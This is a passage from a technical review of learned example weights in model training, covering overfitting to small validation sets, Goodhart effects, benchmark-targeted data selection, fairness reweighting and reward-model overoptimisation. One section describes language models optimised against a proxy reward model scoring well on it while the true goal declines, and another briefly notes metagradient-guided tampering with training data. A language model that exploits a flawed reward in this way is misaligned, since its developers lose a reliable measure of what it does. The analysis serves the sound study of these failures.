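Ding and colleagues argue that the earlier proof has technical flaws because it treats the trained model as if it did not depend on the example weights. The theorem as stated seems to avoid this objection, because its constant L measures how much the loss changes after the model has retrained with the new weights, and restarting from the same point means that nothing else carries over between updates. Ding and colleagues' own analysis leaves the approximation of the hypergradient to future work, which is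 a serious omission for example weights because they affect the validation loss only through the trained model.

They also give a bound that holds with high probability for a single validation sample, whereas the results above hold on average over samples. It is of order β ln M + 1/√M. The second term remains even when β is zero, because any finite sample can be unrepresentative. If the data in the mean example follow a bell curve, the validation loss of a fixed model varies by about 0.28 from one sample of 25 to the next. This variation can easily hide a gap of 0.08, so developers could not detect the overfitting from a single comparison of validation and test loss.

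Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, derived a bound for joint training that depends on the validation loss the algorithm reaches:

$$\sqrt{2\ell\,\hat L_{\text{val}}}\;\beta + \frac{\ell\beta^2}{2}$$

Here ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature of the validation loss, and β measures how far the final model and weights typically move when one validation example changes. For a given β, the bound is smaller when the validation loss is near zero. But a model can reach a loss near zero by memorising the validation set, and β would then probably be large, so a low validation loss is not reassuring by itself.

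*On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments on a related class of problems. With too many updates, or too many training steps per update, the validation error fell while the test error rose. A slightly larger validation set helped.

### Noise in each update

Stability describes the outcome of a whole run. Zhou and colleagues, in their analysis of bias and variance, look at the error in each hypergradient instead. For a strongly convex training loss with condition number κ, they bound the variance of the unrolled hypergradient by

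$$2G^2\left(\frac{(1+\kappa)^2}{N} + \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

where N is the number of training examples and G limits how steep the validation loss can be. The number of training steps is absent, so only more data reduce this bound.

For implicit differentiation, the bound has $(1+4\kappa^2)/M$ in place of $1/M$, which makes that method look far noisier. The difference probably comes from the proofs, because unrolled differentiation computes the same hypergradient as implicit differentiation when run for long enough, so the two must end up with the same variance.

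Errors in separate weight updates accumulate. Zhou and colleagues split the final model's excess loss into several parts. Only the part due to unfinished optimisation shrinks as the number of updates grows, so they recommend stopping early.

More training steps per update can help or harm. In one experiment, the algorithm tuned a separate penalty on the size of each parameter of a linear classifier. On a small heart disease dataset, test accuracy fell from 82.0% with 64 steps to 71.2% with 256. On a larger dataset, it rose from 76.8% to 83.3%. Using more steps also helped Driss and colleagues' reward models, but it seems riskier when data are scarce.

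### Millions of penalties and 50 images

The most extreme overfitting on record also involves a penalty for each parameter. Lorraine and colleagues tried five kinds of model on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 50 training images and 50 validation images from each dataset. Every model reached 100% accuracy on both sets of images but much lower accuracy on the test set.

In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*, Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with a network that had more than 12 million penalties to tune. All their models classified at least 98% of the validation images correctly, but test accuracy again suffered badly.

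These experiments show how completely a model can overfit the validation set, but they do not measure how badly example weights overfit. A training set of 50 images has only 50 example weights, which give far less control over the model than 12 million penalties do.

### Why 15 images were enough for the look-ahead

Surprisingly, reducing the validation set to 15 images lowered the accuracy of Ren and colleagues' look-ahead method by only about two points. No experiment isolates the reason, so the explanations that follow are inference.

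The most likely explanation is that the training data had a very large fault, with 40% of the labels moved into one class. This resembles the mean example with a large b, where even a noisy correction is much better than none.

If this is right, the noise should noticeably hurt performance when there are no wrong labels to correct. In Shu and colleagues' comparison, the look-ahead did perform much worse than ordinary training in that case, although noise may not be the only reason.

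The short horizon does not prevent overfitting to the validation set, because errors can accumulate in the model even though each set of weights lasts only one step. In the mean example, the look-ahead gives weight only to training examples on the same side of θ as the validation mean. It therefore moves θ to the validation mean, just as fully optimised weights do, and the true loss still ends near 1.04.

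The choice of measure may matter too, because Ren and colleagues reported accuracy and Bao and colleagues reported loss.

### Penalties at both levels

Bao and colleagues tried two penalties. The first adds the squared size of the unconstrained numbers from which the weights are computed to the validation loss. An unconstrained number of zero gives a weight of ½, so this penalty pulls the weights towards the same value. The second adds the squared size of the model's parameters to the training loss. They proved that each penalty makes the algorithm more stable, and each reduced overfitting in most of their experiments.

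Neither penalty was better overall, and using both was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone. Too strong a penalty on the parameters could make the optimisation unstable.

The difficulty is choosing the strength. In the mean example, a penalty on unequal weights stops θ part of the way to the validation mean, and the best fraction of the way is

$$\frac{b^2 + 1/N}{b^2 + 1/N + 1/M}$$

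This is 0.25% when b is 0 and 96% when b is 1. The right penalty therefore depends on how wrong the training data are, which is what learning the weights is meant to determine. Developers need more data to tune the penalty.

### Averaging over splits

Zhou and colleagues borrow an idea from cross-validation. They randomly split the available data into training and validation sets several times, compute a hypergradient for each split, and average the results. They recommend five or ten splits. A faster version trains one model per split and updates the weights after every training step.

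Their theorem divides the variance bound by the number of splits as if the splits were independent, but they all reuse the same data. If each split puts 2,000 of 10,000 examples in the validation set, averaging over five splits reduces the variance of a validation average by a factor of about 2.8, and no number of splits can reduce it by more than a factor of 5.

In practice, the test loss on one small dataset improved up to 20 splits and then deteriorated, and on another it improved up to 80. Zhou and colleagues attribute the deterioration to rising bias, because their bound uses the largest bias of any split. That explanation is doubtful, since averaging estimates that share the same expected value does not change their bias.

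A bigger obstacle for example weighting is that the training and validation data usually differ in kind. Randomly mixing mislabelled training images into the validation set would spoil it. Zhou and colleagues therefore moved only the training images that the model classified as correctly labelled in their test with half the training labels wrong. They started with 8,000 training images and 2,000 validation images, and used five splits.

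| Model | Method | Accuracy during joint training | Accuracy when training with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Unrolling, one split | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Linear classifier | Five splits | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Small neural network | Unrolling, one split | 85.9% | 89.5% |
| Small neural network | Five splits | 91.2% | 90.5% |

For the neural network, the advantage shrank from more than five points to one when the learned weights themselves were compared, so most of the gain came from how the model was trained. The validation set also gained images, which could have helped even without averaging. When Zhou and colleagues added averaging to two other methods, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.5 points.

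### PAC-Bayes objectives

PAC-Bayes theory treats the outcome of random training as a distribution over models. It bounds the sampling gap by how far this distribution lies from a reference distribution that depends little on the data. Cherian and colleagues turned such a bound into an objective:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\,\hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) + \zeta\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, w) - \nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)\big\|^2}$$

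Here T is the number of training steps, w stands for any hyperparameters, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the training and validation gradients disagree during training.

The first test of the new objective was to choose input features for a linear model. The data had 500 examples, split equally between training and validation, and only two of the features were related to the target. Ordinary validation loss kept improving as useless features were added, while the new objective selected only the two relevant ones. In the tests with 50 validation images, the new objective raised final test accuracy by an average of 12% over a simple rule that picks the model with the smallest parameters among those with the best validation accuracy.

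Cherian and colleagues chose ζ by its error on new data, which makes the method look better than it should, although they found similar results over a wide range of values. They also acknowledge that the bound is vacuous as proved, because its constant terms are too large. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and their experiments did not test example weights.

The mean example suggests that this penalty may not help there. At every θ, the training and validation gradients differ by twice the distance between the weighted training mean and the validation mean. The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the two means are equal, where the true loss is still 1.04.

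### A second validation set

Developers can use a second validation set to decide when to stop, because loss on the first keeps falling throughout the run. The algorithm adjusts the weights using the first set and saves its progress at intervals, and developers keep the saved version with the lowest loss on the second.

The saved versions depend only on the first set, so the bound for a fixed list applies to the second set. With 1,000 saved versions and 5,000 examples in the second set, the expected gap is at most 0.026. The bound is no longer guaranteed if developers look at the results, change the method and run it again with the same second set.

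A second validation set requires more trusted data. In the mean example, fully optimised weights typically raise the true loss by 0.04. With 25 examples in the second set, the measured difference between the two models has a standard error of 0.08, so the worse model would often score better. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take about 400 examples.

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) describes a test with 5,000 training images, half of them mislabelled, 5,000 validation images for learning the weights, and another 5,000 for tuning other settings. Developers with 10,000 trustworthy images and 5,000 doubtful ones would often do better to train on the trustworthy ones. A second validation set becomes more necessary as validation examples get scarcer, but also harder to spare.

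### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm for using the same held-out data many times. Thresholdout estimates averages, such as a model's average loss, by comparing the average on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If they agree to within a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, which reveals very little about the held-out data. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. It returns no more estimates once the budget runs out.

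The method can handle too few overfitted hypotheses to work with hypergradients. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number it can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. For 200 images, that number is on the order of 40,000. A single validation gradient for Bao and colleagues' digit network contains about 200,000 averages, one for each parameter.

Wrong training labels make this worse because they make the training and validation averages differ even without overfitting, and each large difference uses up budget. Cherian and colleagues warn that restricting access to held-out data in this way can severely and needlessly limit a model's performance.

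Thresholdout is better suited to protecting a second validation set, because developers need only one average from that set for each saved version. The first validation set can replace the training set in Thresholdout's comparison. Both sets then come from the same distribution, so a large difference between their averages is a sign of overfitting to the first.

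## When the validation set is a poor stand-in for the real goal

Unlimited validation data would remove the sampling gap and leave only the proxy gap.

### Improving past the best point

Suppose again that the model is a single number θ. The developers want θ to be 0, so the loss on their goal is θ². The validation distribution differs slightly from that goal, and its loss is (θ − 0.5)², which is lowest at θ = 0.5. Both losses leave out the constant part that no model can remove. Training with equal weights gives θ = −1, and optimising the weights to reduce validation loss moves θ towards 0.5.

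| θ | Validation loss | Loss on the goal | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.25 | 1 | −1.25 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The validation loss falls throughout, but the loss on the goal falls from 1 to 0 over the first two-thirds of the distance and then rises to 0.25. The goal loss minus the validation loss is θ − 0.25, which grows at a constant rate as θ increases. The validation loss falls quickly enough to outweigh this growth only while θ is below 0.

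Optimising fully still beats equal weights in this case, with a loss on the goal of 0.25 instead of 1. Now suppose the training data were better, so that equal weights gave θ = 0.2. The validation loss would still fall, from 0.09 to 0, but the loss on the goal would rise from 0.04 to 0.25, starting with the first step. In this model, full optimisation helps only if equal weights start further from the goal than the validation optimum is. The validation loss falls in both cases, so the developers can't use it to tell which one they are in.

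### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. All four can affect example weights, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. Suppose developers judge many weightings by their loss on medical exam questions. Some weightings will do well partly because they favour texts worded like the exam, which doesn't help patients. The weighting with the lowest loss will therefore usually be less useful to patients than its score suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the shortfall when the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed. If usefulness to patients varies between weightings with a standard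 deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then on average 2²/(2² + 1²), or 80%, of an apparent gain is real. More selection still helps in that case, but by less than it appears to.

The gap between the proxy and the goal can be treated as noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if this noise has a heavier power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy values. Choosing the option with the best score is then harmful. The effect is often milder when the noise comes from a finite validation sample. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of tail the noise has across different weightings.

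Extremal failure happens when optimisation reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Giving medical textbooks somewhat more weight might help a model do better both in examinations and with patients. If textbooks got nearly all the weight, the model might still pass examinations but fail to understand a patient who describes symptoms in everyday words. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate. The closest evidence for extremal failure in data selection comes from filtering text for a single benchmark.

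Causal failure occurs when an intervention breaks a correlation that held without it. Across ordinary language models, exam scores and usefulness to patients probably rise together because both depend on medical knowledge. Giving old exam papers more weight in training teaches a model the question format, which raises its score without adding much knowledge. Gao and colleagues expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in their results, and the same is likely true for example weights. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, an experiment would have to vary format and knowledge separately.

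Adversarial failure requires someone with different aims to tamper with the training data. Engstrom and colleagues showed that metagradients can guide such tampering, although their attack did not target learned example weights.

### Easy and hard validation examples

In *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples*, Jain, Suggala and Shenoy (2024) tested how much the choice of validation data matters by splitting the same pool of data in different ways. They trained an ordinary classifier and measured its margin on each example, which is the probability it gave the correct label minus the highest probability it gave any other label. They then used the examples with the lowest margins, the highest margins or a random selection as the validation set, and trained a weighting network on the rest. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for a large pretrained network.

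| Validation examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easy | 83.17% |
| Random | 83.87% |
| Hard | 85.09% |
| Chosen by a second network during training | 84.94% |
| None (ordinary training) | 84.11% |

Weighting beat ordinary training only when the validation set was made up of hard examples or of examples chosen by the second network, which is also meant to pick hard ones. With easy examples, it did almost a point worse than ordinary training. The ranking was the same on nearly all of the other datasets. Moving hard examples into the validation set also removes them from the training set, but that would be expected to lower accuracy, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement.

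Jain and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and completely flexible networks, their method finds the fraction of the data on which even the best model has the highest loss, and fits a model to that fraction. This is closely related to worst-case training, which looks for the model whose loss on its own worst fraction is lowest. The danger is that the hardest examples are often mislabelled. Jain and colleagues report that choosing low-margin examples is not competitive when label noise is very high.

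A validation set can also differ from the goal and still be useful. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues took validation images from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, or from ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a standard network misclassifies. They compared using these images for validation with adding them to the training set.

| Unusual images | How they were used | Ordinary test images | Unusual test images |
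|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Not used | 75.65% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Added to training | 74.89% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet-R | Validation | 76.14% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Not used | 77.31% | 6.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Added to training | 77.08% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet-A | Validation | 78.12% | 7.9% |

Using the unusual images for validation also improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, whereas adding them to the training set reduced it. A proxy doesn't have to resemble the goal closely if the weightings that perform well on it also suit the goal. In the one-number example, a validation optimum of 0.5 greatly helps a model that starts at −1.

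### Picking and cleaning validation examples

Developers with a noisy dataset can often afford to have people check a few labels. Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, ask which examples to check and use as the validation set. They look for a set that moves the training weights decisively, by maximising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{M} G_i \cdot G^v_j\Big|$$

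where $G_i$ and $G^v_j$ join together the gradients of a training example and a validation example at many points in training. If the inner sum is near zero, the validation set gives no clear signal about example i. Searching all possible sets is infeasible, so they group the training gradients into M clusters and choose the example closest to the centre of each. On handwritten digits and two kinds of photograph, with noisy labels or unequal classes, this beat other ways of choosing in most tests.

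The objective rewards strong signals, whether or not they are right. A set whose labels are all wrong in the same way could score as well as a correct one, so the method depends on people to check the labels. The method also takes every candidate from the training data, so it can't supply kinds of examples that are missing there.

*Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* (Zhang and Pfister, 2021) replaces the human-checked validation set with a store of training examples, which its algorithm refreshes after each pass through the data. The algorithm selects mainly examples whose loss drops most after a training step, because mislabelled examples are usually harder to fit. A random sample would not work, because it would contain about the same proportion of errors as the training data, and equal weights would already be optimal for it.

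When the share of labels replaced at random rose from 40% to 80%, many more errors entered the store, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.2% to 46.7%. Zhang and Pfister attribute the drop to those errors. But the accuracy of Ren and colleagues' look-ahead method fell by almost as much in the same comparison, from 61.3% to 35.1%, although its validation labels were clean. Much of the drop may therefore reflect worse training data. A better test would hold the training noise fixed and vary only the errors in the validation set.

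### Parity through more missed cases

The validation objective can be a poor stand-in for the real goal even when every label is correct. For example, many developers want a medical model to miss the same share of real cases in every group of patients. But they can close a gap between two groups either by making the model miss fewer cases in the group with the higher miss rate or by making it miss more in the other.

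Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show this with preset weights, which come from a formula and not from a validation set:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

These weights make group and outcome independent in the weighted training data. In the most troubling simulation, a minority made up 20% of the patients, and 13.5% of them had the condition, compared with 10% of the other patients. The overall rate was 10.7%, so each minority patient with the condition received a weight of 10.7/13.5, or about 0.79. The model learned to predict the condition less often in the minority.

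| Share of real cases missed | Equal weights | Preset weights |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Majority | 41.0% | 38.9% |
| Gap | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

The gap shrank by about 8 points, and 74% of that came from missing more cases in the minority, an extra 82 per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it would not have revealed the harm. The harm appeared with all six types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried. The decision tree had almost no gap to begin with, and the weights created one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

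The simulations assume accurate records. If doctors had under-diagnosed the minority, its recorded rate might be lower than the majority's, and the same formula would raise its predicted risk. Ionescu and colleagues also did not test learned weights, but an algorithm that adjusted weights to minimise the gap could do so in the same way, because an extra missed case in one group narrows the gap as much as an extra detected case in the other.

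### Choosing text for named benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from language models, because researchers can select training text for one set of benchmarks and test the model on another. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes BETR, a method that converts benchmark questions and a sample of web documents into embeddings, then scores each document by its best similarity rank for any single question. A small classifier learns to predict these scores for the whole collection, and the highest-scoring 10% of the text becomes the training set. BETR therefore gives each document a weight of zero or one to serve a chosen proxy, though it doesn't compute hypergradients.

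The researchers used two groups of benchmarks. Core contains ten standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language, and Noncore contains 39 others. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared BETR with DCLM-Baseline, an established filter.

| Text selected by | Core | Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
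| BETR, targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Targeting Core raised the Core score 1.7 points above that of the established filter, DCLM-Baseline, but left the Noncore score 2.1 points below it. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, because even ten varied benchmarks stopped being a good guide to general ability once they became the target. The same pattern appeared with a second collection of text. The comparison shows that developers would have done better on Noncore with a different filter. It doesn't show that targeting Core was worse than using no filter.

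Narrower targets did more damage. In smaller runs, the researchers selected text for each of the ten Core benchmarks separately. The model trained on text selected for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, got the best WinoGrande score of any selection. But it scored only 27.7% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, whereas a model trained on text selected for all ten benchmarks scored 48.9%. Training on unfiltered text gave an average of 56.0 over the ten benchmarks, and five of the ten single-benchmark selections gave a lower average than that.

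*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also compares targeted selection with a random control, using two groups of tasks (one of seven and one of three) and two collections of web text. The figures below are percentage-point differences from random selection.

| Text selected for | Tested on | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks | The same seven | +3.31 | +1.84 |
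| Three tasks | The same three | +1.20 | +1.85 |
| Three tasks | The other seven | −1.68 | −1.67 |

Selecting text for the three tasks therefore made the model worse on the other seven than selecting text for no particular task. But text selected for the seven tasks helped with the three about as much as text selected for the three themselves. Whether a proxy harms other abilities depends on the proxy, so developers can't assume either that a gain on one benchmark will carry over to others or that it won't.

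Neither study measured how performance on untargeted tasks changed as selection for the same target grew stronger, so they show losses like those at the end of the one-number example, but not the rise and fall that led to them.

### The comparison with reward models

Gao and colleagues traced that whole curve for reward models, which score a language model's answers. They replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model so that they could measure the true goal exactly. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, then optimised answers for the proxy's score. In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen.

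They measured optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised distribution of answers and the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The improvement in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. It rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. They attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, as regressional failure under their assumptions would only slow the improvement.

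The one-number example has exactly the best-of-n form. If θ has moved a distance x from −1, the loss on the goal has improved by

$$1 - (x - 1)^2 = x\,(2 - x)$$

which peaks at x = 1. Starting from 0.2, the improvement is x(−0.4 − x), which is negative from the start. The match is only one of shape, because x is a distance between parameters and d is a distance between distributions of answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the share of comparisons that these models won. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

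Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The best of m normal draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 ln m). The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Once the data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies the achievable gain by only about 1.4.

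In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) fitted the peak gold score well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the experiments are better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

Example weights follow the same general pattern. As an optimiser improves an imperfect measure, the goal also improves for a while, and how far it is safe to go depends on the quality of the measure. But the sources of error differ. In both studies, the gold model labels the proxy's training data, so the proxy errs because it has too little data or capacity, and more comparisons would help reduce this error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out another source, the difference between what human judges choose and what people actually want. A gap between examination questions and patients' questions is closer to this second kind.

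Weights also have less freedom than a language model that writes its own answers. Reinforcement learning can lead the model to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model may score these far too high. Validation loss doesn't have this weakness, because developers compute it on fixed examples with known answers. Weights can also only change how much each existing training example counts. Suppose the training targets in the one-number example were −2.2, −1 and 0.2. Equal weights would again give −1, but no weights could move θ beyond 0.2, so the loss on the goal could not end above 0.04, however long the algorithm optimised the weights towards 0.5.

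The same restriction offers little protection when the training data, like a large collection of web text, contain almost everything. Text selected for WinoGrande was ordinary web text, yet the model trained on it scored little better than chance on MMLU. Developers also have no formula like Aouad and colleagues' for working out how far example weights can safely move.

### Broader and worst-group objectives

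One option is to use a broader proxy. When BETR targeted random subsets of the 39 Noncore benchmarks, performance on Core stayed flat from one benchmark to five, then rose steadily as more were added. Targeting all 39 gave slightly better Core results than DCLM-Baseline, even though BETR had used no Core questions. A varied set of benchmarks probably works because their quirks partly cancel out.

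Averaging over several validation groups cancels their errors only if the errors point in different directions. In the one-number example, two groups with best values of −0.5 and 0.5 average to 0, which is the goal. Groups at 0.5 and 0.7 average 0.6, which is worse than using the first alone. If every benchmark in a large set is a written test, adding more of them does little to measure performance in conversations with patients.

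An average can also hide a small group that does badly. A worst-group objective instead minimises the highest loss in any group. Making the better-off group worse never improves this objective, but an algorithm can still do so while lowering the highest loss. In Ionescu and colleagues' simulation, the highest miss rate fell from 41.0% to 38.9%, so the change would have counted as an improvement on a worst-group measure even though more cases were missed in the minority.

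Worst-group objectives are also more sensitive to bad data. Suppose a third validation group has wrong labels and a best value of 3.5. Minimising the average loss over the groups at −0.5, 0.5 and 3.5 gives θ = 1.17 and a loss on the goal of 1.36. Minimising the worst loss gives θ = 1.5 and a loss of 2.25, because only the two most extreme groups determine the result. Developers should check the labels of the hardest group before letting it determine the weights.

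### Limits on departing from equal weights

If the proxy is reliable only near ordinary models, developers can limit how far the example weights move. *Embedded Agency* remarks that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, which suggests this remedy.

In the one-number example, the developers could add a penalty of λ(θ − s)² to the validation loss, where s is the result of equal weights. The model then ends at

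$$\theta = \frac{0.5 + \lambda s}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ = 0.5 and s = −1, this is 0. With s = 0.2 instead, it is 0.4, and the loss on the goal rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The penalty reduces the harm in the second case but can't prevent it, because any movement towards the proxy increases the loss on the goal. Choosing λ correctly therefore requires knowing where the goal is.

Choosing what to limit is also a problem. A floor on the effective number of examples is not enough, since small changes to the weights did harm in the mean example. A more direct approach would be to limit the change in the model's predictions, as a divergence penalty does for language models. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty acted much like early stopping. It did not give a higher gold score at any given distance from the original model, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

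The right amount of selection also changes with scale. For BETR, the best share of text to keep rose from about 3% for models trained with 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³. These shares were best for the targeted benchmarks themselves, so they are a reason to filter data less strictly for large models even if the proxy gap is ignored. A filter tuned on a small model may discard far too much text for a large one.

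### Stopping on independent evidence

A second dataset for deciding when to stop can also help with the proxy gap, but only if it represents the goal better than the first does. In the one-number example, developers with such data would stop at θ = 0 when starting from −1, and would keep equal weights when starting from 0.2.

Engstrom and colleagues chose settings using separate examples from the same benchmarks as their targets, so those examples could not show that a benchmark measured the wrong thing. An independent test of the medical model would use real questions from patients and have doctors check the answers.

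Data that represent the real goal are usually scarce, so it makes sense to use them to choose among a few saved models rather than to learn the weights. Choosing among ten models takes far fewer examples than setting a million weights. By the bound for a fixed list, 200 examples keep the expected sampling gap below about 0.08 for ten models and a loss between 0 and 1. The ten should include the model trained with equal weights.

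Developers can also use independent evidence to update the proxy. With reward models, they sometimes collect new human judgements as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance d among k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd ln k but would not change regressional failure. When learning example weights, the equivalent would be to collect new validation examples wherever the latest model fails its users. The formula was not tested even for reward models, and it may not apply to example weights.

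### Auditing what the weights did not optimise

An audit measures the finished model on tasks not used to set the weights. The Noncore benchmarks did this for BETR, and without them, selecting data for Core would have looked like a clear success. For a model that affects different groups of people, Ionescu and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rates alongside any measure of parity. Developers need the same figures for a model trained with equal weights, since a poor result alone doesn't show that the weighting caused it.

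The most useful audits test abilities that the weights were not optimised to improve. Training on text selected for a reading test should not damage a model's arithmetic, but only an arithmetic test can show whether it has. Audits still detect only the losses that someone thought to test for, so even 39 benchmarks cannot replace observing how people use the model.

Audits also become less reliable with repeated use. If developers reject every weighting that fails an audit, the audit becomes part of the selection. The BETR study points out that researchers already design supposedly general filters by testing them on standard benchmarks and keeping what works, so those benchmarks are implicit targets. Developers can slow this loss of reliability by reserving some tests for the final decision and replacing them once they have influenced the design.
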